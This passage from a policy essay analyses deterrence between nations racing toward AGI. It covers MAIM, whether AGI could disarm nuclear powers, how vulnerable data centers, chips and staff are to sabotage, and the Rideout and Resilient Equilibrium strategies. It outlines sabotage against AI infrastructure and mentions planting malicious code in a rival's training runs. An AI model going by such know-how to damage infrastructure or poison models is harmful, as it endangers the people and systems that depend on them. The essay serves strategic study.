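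Delaney thinks that whether states *should* want MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence with and without the extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Reasonable people could accept all his probabilities and still disagree on the policy.

### Nuclear terms and their counterparts

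| Nuclear term | Attacking the project | Disarming the rival with AGI's weapons | Getting there first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First strike | Sabotage, cyberattack or physical attack on an AI project | An attack that disables nuclear forces, or a defense that makes them useless | Reaching superintelligence with a large lead |
| Attacker | Usually the state that is behind | The state that has AGI | The state that is ahead |
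| Target | Data centers, chips, power, models, people | Submarines, missiles, bombers, command systems | No counterpart: nothing is hit |
| What the victim has left | All its armed forces and most of its know-how | Little or nothing to retaliate with | Everything, but perhaps not for long |
| Survivable force | Existing nuclear forces; also a project that can resume after an attack | Nuclear weapons that AGI can't find, disable or intercept | The means to sabotage the leader's project |
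| Second strike | Retaliation against the attacker, probably beyond its AI sector | Nuclear retaliation with whatever survives | No true counterpart: sabotage has to come before the leader can use its system |
| Mutual vulnerability | Both sides' AI projects | Both sides' cities, until the attack succeeds | Both sides' AI projects, if both remain open to sabotage |
| Unmistakable moment of attack | Present for a missile strike; absent for covert sabotage | Present for a physical attack; less clear for a cyberattack | No counterpart: capability grows by degrees |
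| Effect of protecting AI projects | Stabilizing, because an attack gains less | No direct effect on whether nuclear forces survive | Destabilizing, because rivals lose the means to stop a bid for dominance |

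## Could AGI take away a rival's ability to retaliate?

Reaching AGI first would justify an all-out race, or an attack on a rival's project, only if it gave the winner a power over nuclear-armed states that nobody has today. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that this power would have to be the ability to carry out a disarming strike or mount a near-perfect defense, and that AGI is unlikely to supply either. He uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, so he intends his argument to cover systems far more capable than people.

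### A wrestling match and an auction

Fearon starts from Schelling's point that nuclear weapons are revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, rather than because they are so destructive. Before 1945, a country that lost on the battlefield usually also lost its means of hurting the winner, so a country's safety depended on the size of its forces, and therefore on its population and economy. A country with a few survivable nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities.

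Fearon uses North Korea as an example of a poor country that is quite secure against invasion. North Korea also shows how little a stronger state gains from its advantage without invading. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it stop the Kim regime from developing nuclear weapons.

He compares a major war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to go further tends to get its way. A state that is losing the conventional war can still raise its bid. Kim Jong Un would probably bid very high to stay in power, and no outside government cares nearly as much about removing him. AGI would make its owner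 stronger militarily without making it care more about the outcome.

Even in this kind of auction, conventional strength still matters. Fearon accepts that a state with AGI might seize territory that its rival values too little to risk nuclear war over, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also accepts that AGI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. This concession is larger than he suggests, because he lists Taiwan among the places that nuclear powers might care about enough to risk nuclear war. He guesses that better targeting would favor defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground.

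### Finding everything at once

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at nearly the same time. Fearon objects that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work.

Destroying all of a large nuclear force requires a very high success rate against each target. Suppose the defender has 10 submarines, 100 mobile launchers and 20 bombers, and the attacker destroys each of these 130 targets with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that nothing survives is *q*¹³⁰. If *q* is 99 percent, that chance is about 27 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying everything, the attacker needs *q* to be about 99.92 percent.

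Real failures would not be independent. If the attacker had misunderstood how launcher crews hide in wartime, it might miss thirty launchers for the same reason. The attacker's inability to run a realistic test is therefore a more serious problem than the number of targets. An engineer who wants to be 95 percent sure that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time needs about 300 trials without a failure. Fearon contrasts a disarming strike, which happens once, with air traffic control, which runs every day. A state could still test parts of its plan by firing missiles at a range and following its rival's submarines for years. But the rival has no reason to reveal its wartime hiding places and decoys in peacetime. AGI might produce better simulations, but those also rest on assumptions, and Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or badly misleading.

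The defender can make all this harder with little effort by deploying decoys or randomizing its choices. In Fearon's example, a general chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private. No amount of intelligence can reveal the plan before the order goes out, because the information needed to predict the coin toss isn't available. A launcher crew could choose its next hiding place in the same way.

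A country can also launch nuclear weapons from places an attacker isn't watching. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very fast, long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that it might one day hide on the seabed. Fearon thinks American missile defense was one of the reasons for developing it. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where a rival's antisubmarine forces can't go.

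He thinks a perfect defense would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a rival could smuggle small bombs into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. To protect nuclear command systems from cyberattacks, he favors isolating them more rigorously from outside networks.

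Fearon compares arguments like "AGI would also catch the smugglers" to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He says that if AGI can do anything that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to get it first wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

### Would better sensors solve the problem?

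In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that, within the first quarter of the new century, it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist says that new military computers and networks repeatedly fall short of such predictions, and he thinks theoretical computer science explains why. Lin (2025) sets out the reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

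One problem is that sensor data may be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted false information. An analyst, human or machine, then needs a theory about which data to ignore. The analyst can't get that theory from the data, since any data that seemed to support it might be wrong too.

The remaining difficulty is computational, because many arrangements of enemy forces could explain the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some arrangements, but they also add to the work of checking which ones fit. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical launchers before and after they move. There are 3,628,800 ways to match the launchers in the two pictures, but a computer can find the best match quickly without trying them all. With a third picture there are about 13 trillion combinations, and for three or more pictures no known method is guaranteed to find the best match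 quickly as the number of launchers grows. Ten launchers would still be manageable, but hundreds of launchers mixed with decoys, over many pictures, might not be. An answer is also useless to an attacker if the launchers have moved by the time it arrives.

According to Fearon, Geist claims to be certain that AGI could not combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Lin is more cautious, noting that the mathematical result about this difficulty concerns the worst case and that real battlefields may usually be easier. Lin adds that approximate answers take far less computing than perfect ones, provided that the simplifying assumptions behind them are right.

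Both points matter more for an ordinary battle than for a disarming strike. A commander who finds 90 percent of the enemy's tanks is in a very good position, but an attacker who finds 90 percent of 100 nuclear launchers still faces the other ten. The defender can also arrange its forces to make a disarming strike as hard as possible.

Geist's argument also depends on the launchers looking alike, which makes the matching problem hard. A new sensor that could tell them apart would make it easy, however many pictures there were. His argument is therefore strong against the idea that cleverer analysis of existing kinds of data would expose nuclear forces, but weaker against the idea that AGI would invent new kinds of sensors.

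Lin emphasizes that the defender would adapt, which he says most analyses omit. It knows its own weapons better than the attacker does, and can test possible countermeasures on simulated attacks. States responded to missile defenses by putting several warheads on each missile and adding devices to help them get through, and air forces responded to radar by jamming it and flying low. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the defender. According to a review in Insight Turkey, he describes "fog-of-war machines", systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar.

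### The case for AGI-made superweapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues also list a "fog of war machine" among the superweapons that might upset the nuclear balance. Its effect probably depends on who has one. A defender could use it to hide launchers, which would make retaliation more certain, but an attacker could use it to hide preparations for a strike and leave the victim less time to respond.

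*Superintelligence Strategy* divides superweapons according to what their owner could do with them. Those that give "subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disabling their nuclear weapons. Examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and advanced drones. Those that give a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance. The paper's examples are sensors that make the ocean transparent, systems that pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile defense that stops retaliation. It adds that there may be superweapons no one can yet foresee.

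Fearon's auction is a good argument against worrying about subnuclear dominance, because a country whose power grid has collapsed still has its missiles and a strong reason to threaten to use them. The argument doesn't apply to strategic monopoly, which would take away the country's ability to make that threat. But the list of weapons that might bring about such a monopoly is short, and it contains only possibilities that have not been worked out as designs.

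The more persuasive argument is that a rival might have to deal with many new weapons at once if superintelligence sped up all military innovation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep designing better successors, might give one state a decisive advantage. It quotes the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

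In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to submarines. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a hundred years at the old pace. The science would then be fifty years beyond what planners expected it to reach by the time the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines retires. That submarine would not yet have made its first deployment. Three NATO countries and Russia depend heavily on submarines that are hard to find.

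The example has some basis in physics. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and superconducting sensors are exceptionally sensitive to such disturbances. Superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea in large numbers. AI is beginning to help researchers search for these materials, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

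Pruet and colleagues present this as a scenario and make no forecast. They report that experts disagree about whether AI will speed up science at all. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down, because researchers who get good predictions from a wrong theory may keep it longer. Pruet and colleagues think the evidence for a substantial acceleration is growing, but they see no sound way yet to project its size.

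Submarines are the best example for the view that AGI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate, because a navy needs decades to replace a fleet. But even after AGI discovered how to detect submarines, someone would have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across the oceans and connect them to weapons. Fearon argues that AGI's inventions in general have to pass through factories, budgets and military organizations before they change anything. A rival that noticed the work could shift its weapons to launchers, bombers or lakes. The attacker would need all these other forces to become vulnerable during the same period, before the rival adapted. If the rival had AI that was nearly as good, its countermeasures would also be advancing quickly.

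A disarming strike therefore seems to require a large lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a state could easily get one. They divide AI capability into numbered levels and suggest that a state may need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15 to dominate them. Supporters of racing tend to assume that, at some level, a one-level lead is enough. Catching up may also be easier than pushing forward, and rivals can steal a leading model. Most people put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop the best-resourced states. They still leave the question open, because AI that keeps finding more efficient ways to train its successors might build up a lead very quickly.

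Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon on different grounds. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that we can't currently conceive of, and they take him to be discounting the threat because of this difficulty. They answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were once hard to imagine, and biological warfare is now a real risk. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

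This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it isn't evidence that a disarming weapon is possible. It also doesn't address Fearon's more specific claims, such as the one about the coin toss. And if people are the gorillas, even winning the race is unattractive, since it is unclear whether any government would control the system. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing. On the evidence so far, AGI would be unlikely to disarm the United States, Russia or China unless one state kept a very large lead for long enough to build and deploy the necessary hardware. A country with a small arsenal and few places to hide it would be easier to disarm.

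### What a partial gain would do

AGI could make a first strike more effective but still far from safe. Fearon accepts that if a state's nuclear forces stayed as they are while its rival acquired AGI, the rival might expect less damage from retaliation than before. He doubts that this would lead to a premeditated attack, because the attacker still couldn't test its plan and would seldom have enough to gain. He is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike.

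In the surprise-attack game, a side strikes once the probability it assigns to being attacked passes *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the loss from striking a rival that would have waited and *b* is the extra loss from being struck first. In the original example, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so the threshold was two thirds. Suppose one state uses AGI to find half of its rival's launchers. It would now suffer less retaliation, so its *a* falls to, say, 1 and its threshold to one half. Its rival would lose more by being struck first, so the rival's *b* rises to, say, 3 and its threshold falls to two fifths. The numbers are only illustrative, but both sides are now readier to strike, though only one gained a new capability. The state whose forces became more vulnerable is the more dangerous of the two because its threshold is lower. Neither would attack in calm times, because *a* is still greater than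 zero for both.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, none of which requires completely disarming a rival. Fast autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces or, without crossing an obvious red line, do enough damage to make the victim escalate. AI could help intelligence agencies locate warheads and submarines, and a state that merely believes its rival can do this may put its forces on hair-trigger alert. Militaries that rely on AI for decisions may leave themselves less time to notice a mistake. In the game, the weapons and the intelligence change *a* and *b*, while having less time to decide makes it harder to correct a false estimate of the rival's intentions.

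A state that fears for its retaliatory force will try to restore it, but Fearon warns that the remedies may create new risks. The last column of the table lists the likely drawback of each remedy.

| What AGI might improve | How the rival could respond | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection of submarines | Move them to large lakes; use decoys | The attacker has a much smaller area to search |
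| Detection of mobile launchers | Build more launchers and decoys | The other side sees a buildup and responds with its own |
| Detection of bombers | Keep some in the air | Accidents become more likely |
| Missile defense | Hide bombs in the other country or near its ports | Someone finds, steals or sets off a bomb |
| Interference with missiles in flight | Program them in advance, with no contact after launch | Nobody can correct a launch made by mistake |

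Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that the fear of losing the ability to retaliate could change how states use AI. He is writing about AI built for particular tasks, not AGI. He expects states that are confident in their second strike to have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, and states that lack confidence to be more willing to let machines make decisions. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows the same logic, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Horowitz also expects people to overrate new technology early on, so a state might trust an automated warning system too much when it has the least experience with it.

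Geist likewise thinks that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay safe, and Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch. When a state would act on such a fear, justified or not, is a separate question that also matters for attacks on AI projects.

The speed of AI progress matters even if a disarming strike never becomes possible. If a state sees its submarines becoming easier to find over twenty years, it can design quieter ones, build more launchers and negotiate. If this happens in two years, it can deploy decoys, but its other options are mostly measures such as keeping bombers in the air, hiding weapons abroad and letting local commanders launch without orders.

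## Can an AI project be made to survive an attack?

Cold War planners protected their missiles by hiding them, hardening their silos and building more of them. Some analysts now recommend the same for AI projects, in case a rival that expects to lose the race tries to sabotage the leader's work. The advice suits some parts of a project much better than others. The owner of a model can copy its weights in an afternoon, but a chip plant takes years to build and can't be moved.

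### Data centers, chips, power, weights and people

Data centers are the easiest part of an AI project to find and hit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and almost all of it ends up as heat. Hendrycks and Khoja think this heat makes such sites hard to put underground. Rock would stop a conventional missile, but the heat would still have to be released, and infrared satellites could detect it.

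The owner could spread the work across many sites instead. Nineteen 50-megawatt sites would match the power of Colossus 2, and each would look much like an ordinary commercial data center. But the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and links between cities are slower than cables inside a building. Engineers can let each site work alone for longer before it shares its results, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. Delaney says sabotage might fail partly because of distributed training and hardened underground sites. He adds that compute is now very centralized, and that the time and money needed to defend it might let China catch up.

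Chips are small and easy to ship, so an owner could keep spares. This is expensive, because the spares can't be used for research while they are in storage and better chips soon replace them. Chip plants are a worse problem. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, and its plants depend on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This would hurt the attacker too, since its own industries also need chips.

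Delaney's examples of covert sabotage include hiring local criminals to damage a data center's grid connection or cut its fiber-optic cables. On-site generators help during a short outage, but utilities often wait more than a year for a new large transformer.

A model's weights are the easiest part of an AI project to save. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An owner can keep copies in a dozen vaults, and no missile strike would destroy them all. But each copy can also be stolen, and any flaw in the original will be in its backups too. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or just claim to have done so, and leave the US government unable to trust its own models for sensitive work.

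Nobody can destroy a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so an attack can't leave anyone who still has the computers to run it with less than the best open model. That minimum was fairly high in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American firm Anthropic, scored 58 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi gave its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro a score of 46.3. Because Xiaomi is Chinese, the gap also roughly indicates how far Chinese developers lag, though it doesn't convert neatly into months and unpublished Chinese models may be stronger.

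People are the one part of an AI project that its owner cannot copy or store. Many leading researchers live in a few cities under their own names, and training new ones takes years. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that protecting a worker from assassination or corruption is very different from protecting a data center from a missile. If AI systems take over more of the research, more of the know-how will be stored in the model weights, and the project will depend less on its staff and more on its data centers.

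| Part | Concentrated? | Copyable? | Hideable? | Replaceable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers | Yes, at the frontier | Only by building more | Poorly when large; better when small and scattered | In months or years |
| Chips | In the data centers | Only by buying spares | Yes, in storage | Quickly, if the plants still run |
| Chip plants | Extremely | No, in any useful time | No | In years |
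| Power supply | At each large site | Partly, with generators | Poorly | In days for a cable, often over a year for a transformer |
| Weights | No, once copied | Almost for free | Yes | From any clean backup |
| People | In a few firms and cities | No | Poorly | In years |

### How long would an attack delay a project?

To see which losses matter most, suppose a project has 100 units of compute and plans to double that every year. It will install another 100 units at a steady rate over the next twelve months. An attack today destroys 70 of the existing units but does not damage the chip plants, or the buildings and power connections for the new equipment.

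A year after the attack, the project has 130 units instead of 200. Without the attack it would have reached 130 in under four months, so it is a little over eight months behind. In the second year it installs 200 units as planned and ends with 330 instead of 400, so it is only about four months behind. The delay shrinks because most of the equipment it now owns was installed after the attack.

Now suppose the attacker leaves the data centers alone and stops chip deliveries for a year. The project stays at 100 units and ends the year one year behind its old plan. It catches up only if the plants later produce chips faster than they would have without the attack. For a fast-growing project, losing the supply of new chips for a year is worse than losing most of the chips it has.

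The model assumes that the attacker strikes once. Sabotage every few months could keep a project behind for as long as the attacks continued. Frightened investors and staff might also do more damage than the explosions. The model counts only compute, so it leaves out the research that people could continue on the surviving machines.

### Surviving with the lead, or with the means to retaliate

A nuclear force only has to keep enough weapons to do unacceptable damage, however many the attacker has left. An AI project in a race needs more than that, because its owner cares about being ahead. In the model above, an attack that destroys half of a project's compute sets it back six months in the first year, which is Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of the entire American lead over China. The American project could survive with its weights, staff and chip orders intact and still lose its lead,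 which is what the attacker wanted.

Survival alone also doesn't let a project's owner retaliate. The owner could use a copy of the weights kept in a vault to find weaknesses in the attacker's networks, but would still need computers to run the model and a cyber force ready to use the results.

The counterpart of a second strike is therefore retaliation by the state's existing armed forces, which are mostly separate from the AI project. Mueller thinks that the American nuclear arsenal and conventional military may do much to discourage a large-scale attack on American AI infrastructure, and that the same holds for China, although its nuclear force is smaller. Destroying every data center in the United States would leave American submarines intact. In this respect the AI race starts from a much safer position than the nuclear standoff of the early 1950s, when a surprise attack would have targeted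 the bombers needed to retaliate.

### Are there too many targets?

In March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), arguing that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Mazarr has since repeated the point. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects have weak points. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a project with many weak points can still belong to a sector that is too big to knock out.

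The number of sites an attacker has to destroy depends on whether the work can move between them. Suppose a country has 40 large data centers and the most advanced training run needs four of them working together. If the run can't move, the attacker only has to destroy one of the four. With a 90 percent chance of success against each site, an attack on all four stops the run about 99.99 percent of the time. If the owner can shift the run to any four sites that survive, the attacker has to destroy at least 37 of the 40. At the same odds per site, an attack on all 40 succeeds only about 42 percent of the time.

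These numbers are illustrative, but they help explain how Mueller and Delaney can both be right. Mueller says the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively, while Delaney says compute is concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Mueller is describing the whole sector, much of which could eventually take over the work. Delaney's point applies best to the few sites where the most advanced work happens. To move a run in an emergency, the American government might have to take computers from competing private firms. This might be easier for Beijing, since Mueller describes the Chinese AI sector as more centrally controlled.

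Some attacks don't require hitting each site separately. A hidden flaw in software that every data center uses would affect all 40 sites at once, however far apart they were, so redundancy protects against such a flaw much less well than against missiles. Delaney notes that a few nuclear warheads detonated high in the atmosphere might also damage grids and electronics across the continental United States and set AI development back by years. That would be an enormous escalation, and it would leave American submarines at sea able to retaliate.

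Sabotage also has to happen in time. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt a project. The attacker would have to use that time to find the right sites. Power lines and chip deliveries can show where the compute is, but not what it is computing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

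Today, a state could probably delay a leading project by some months, especially if it attacked several parts at once. Stopping a determined great power for years looks much harder without using nuclear weapons or cutting off its supply of chips. MAIM can work with delays if states use them to negotiate, but a delay of a few months is a weak punishment for a bid for dominance, because the prize is supposed to be so large.

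### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three approaches. A state can make the attack unlikely to succeed ("protect and preempt"), make the consequences for the attacker too severe ("threaten and respond"), or make not attacking more attractive ("reassure and reward").

Protection includes active defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. These measures work whether or not an attacker believes the owner's promises. But the owner has to spend money and slow the project down before any attack happens, and the more a state values getting AGI first, the more that delay will seem to matter. Partial protection may also be worth little, because an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. If an attack costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks do, an attacker may try it even with a tiny chance of success.

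The "preempt" half of this approach is to destroy the rival's means of attack before it can use them. Mueller warns that this could trigger a major war between the United States and China.

Threats of retaliation look cheaper, because the United States already pays for a military designed to fight China, but they are hard to make credible. A nuclear threat can work even if the rival thinks it is probably a bluff, because even a small chance of catastrophe is bad enough. Some attacks, though, are too limited or too ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, and neither side knows exactly which ones. A state can make a smaller threat more believable by committing to it publicly. It can also announce red lines, but a rival may then safely do anything short of crossing them.

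The victim also has to know whom to punish. No state could bomb American data centers anonymously, but a cyberattack, a fire or a murder may leave doubt about who did it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. Players took the part of American policymakers while China stirred up anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide who was responsible, and what to do, quickly enough to be useful. Scripted games can't show how often this would happen in a real crisis, but these suggest that punishment would be least reliable against the attacks a cautious saboteur is most likely to choose.

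Reassurance aims to reduce the fear that would motivate an attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the AGI race. To reassure them, the United States could offer joint development between American and Chinese firms, let China see more of its work, or deliberately leave its own AI infrastructure open to attack.

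He is cautious about all of these. Reputations change slowly, and rivals tend to believe the actions that fit their suspicions. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival thinks it could strike back hard enough to prevent bad behavior. A promise of benefits is as easy to break as a threat, so it works best when the benefits continue for as long as the other side behaves. Leaving the American AI sector open to attack would also be difficult, physically because of its size and politically because private firms own most of it.

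A state can combine the approaches, and Mueller expects most would, but some of them conflict. A state can't maximize both the protection of its AI project and the reassurance rivals get from the project being vulnerable. Openness about AI work may calm a rival but also help it choose targets. The Soviets saw the same risk in Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan.

The conflict can be sharp when choosing where to build a data center. The MAIM proposal is to build data centers far from cities. Mueller mentions that placing assets near civilians can make threats of retaliation more credible, because an attack then looks more likely to escalate. A remote site is easier to decide to attack because the attack would do less harm.

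Protecting an AI project doesn't always conflict with reassuring a rival. Spare data centers and better locks give a state hardly any power to attack anyone, and better methods of tracing attackers help in every case. A government can also reassure its rival without exposing a data center, by talking to it, sharing information about accidents, or not exaggerating what AGI will do for its military. Mueller admits that officials have little control over such exaggeration, because companies have strong reasons to talk AGI up to investors.

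### AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout is one of two strategies that build on protection. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards, without having to launch on warning. AGI Rideout aims to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders. It isn't a plan to win the race or slow it down.

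Rideout has two parts. The United States would make its AI sector more resilient, so that an attacker would gain less and cause less disruption. It would also develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that rivals build with AI, in case a rival gets a dangerous weapon first even though the American project is untouched. If each new weapon can be countered before it decides a war, a country can survive being second, and the fear of losing the race gives states less reason to attack.

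Mueller and coauthors don't think this depends on AGI arriving suddenly. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller said most of their argument would apply to any advanced AI with similar capabilities, whether or not it was a single general system.

An anonymous blogger's review of the paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises several objections. The most serious is that AI improving itself at machine speed could widen the gap faster than anyone can build countermeasures, so riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Beijing might also see hardened data centers as preparation for a breakout, a dash to a decisive position before rivals can respond. The reviewer also finds the paper inconsistent about intelligence gathering. It criticizes MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet by the reviewer's account it proposes a new National Intelligence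 Center for AI to spot dangerous uses of AI early.

The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks because filling an ocean with new sensors takes ships, factories and tests, which are easier to observe than capability inside a data center. A false alarm is also less dangerous under Rideout, where it wastes money on an unnecessary countermeasure, than under MAIM, where it could lead to an attack on another great power. The objection about speed is much stronger, and resilience alone isn't enough to overcome it.

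Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, deals with the rival more directly. He thinks superintelligence will come gradually, so he expects the main danger to be a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI system that its owner can't control.

The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. They could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would use its intelligence services to identify attackers and to follow the other's progress. Each would keep investing in AI, and would protect both its AI sector and the rest of its society by improving cybersecurity and disaster recovery and by practicing how to operate when systems fail.

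Mazarr doesn't expect the promises to have much effect by themselves, because the two governments trust each other too little. The investment and the resilience have to make the promises believable by reducing what either side could gain by breaking them. He also wants each side to keep varied means of retaliation, which are closer to a second strike than anything in the AI project itself.

Mazarr's strategy shares Rideout's weakness if progress is fast. He concedes that a single threshold that made a state face strategic defeat could change how leaders think, but he expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and obviously enough so to calm them. According to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, which gives him some support for now.

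### Exposed projects or protected ones

Rideout looks more like the policy that Cold War strategists recommended, because both reduce what an attacker can gain by striking first. But those strategists also cared about what a protected weapon could do. The early Polaris missile was hard to find but too inaccurate to be much use against hardened silos, so it could punish the Soviet Union without threatening to disarm it. The later Trident D-5 was also hard to find, but it was accurate enough to attack Soviet forces. Protecting a missile like that makes its owner safer and the rival less safe.

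If the leading AI project can't produce a way to disarm a great power, or would need many years to do so, it resembles Polaris. Protecting it then removes a rival's reason to attack and gives the rival little new to fear. Following MAIM's advice to leave it exposed would keep a tempting target in place for no good reason.

If an AI project could soon lead to a disarming weapon, it resembles the Trident D-5 missile, and hardening it would protect what its rival fears most. The nuclear idea of stability then favors limiting the project, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses. The purpose of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is closer to that idea. But MAIM would still need reliable sabotage, intelligence good enough to time the sabotage, and two governments willing to leave their projects vulnerable even though each could gain by secretly hardening its own.

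Polaris is the better comparison for the United States, Russia and China at present, given Fearon's case against a disarming strike and the size of the lead that one would require. A country with a few launchers and nowhere to hide them has more reason to make the comparison with Trident. Rideout fits the large powers better, provided they spend on its second part, the countermeasures that keep their own retaliatory forces safe. They need those countermeasures because hardening data centers doesn't protect submarines that the other side has learned to find.

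## When would a state attack a rival's AI project rather than wait?

Protection lowers what an attacker could gain, but a state's decision to attack also depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. In Schelling's surprise-attack game, a state strikes because it thinks the other side is about to. A state losing the race to AGI would have a preventive motive, because it fears what its rival could do in a few years.

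Karl Mueller writes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that the AI race would cause a war only if AI gave some leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed to stop them. He thinks the most likely motive is preventive. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that fear of a rival's rapid rise could lead leaders to take preventive action.

Governments have an incentive to call such an attack preemptive because, as Mueller notes, a preemptive war may be legal and a preventive one usually isn't. Both kinds of attack were widely debated after September 11, 2001, when American leaders revised their national security strategy (RAND, 2006). They called the new policy preemption, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq was preventive in the stricter sense because no Iraqi attack was imminent. A government that bombed a rival's data centers would probably also claim to be acting at the last moment.

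### A promise that the stronger side won't keep

James Fearon gave the standard account of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thirty years before he wrote about AGI. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that states may still fail to reach one because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, since each has reason to bluff. They may also face what he called a commitment problem, where the settlement depends on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep.

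Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and war costs each side 10. Fighting now is therefore worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10). Sharing the territory equally is worth 50 to each, so both should prefer to share.

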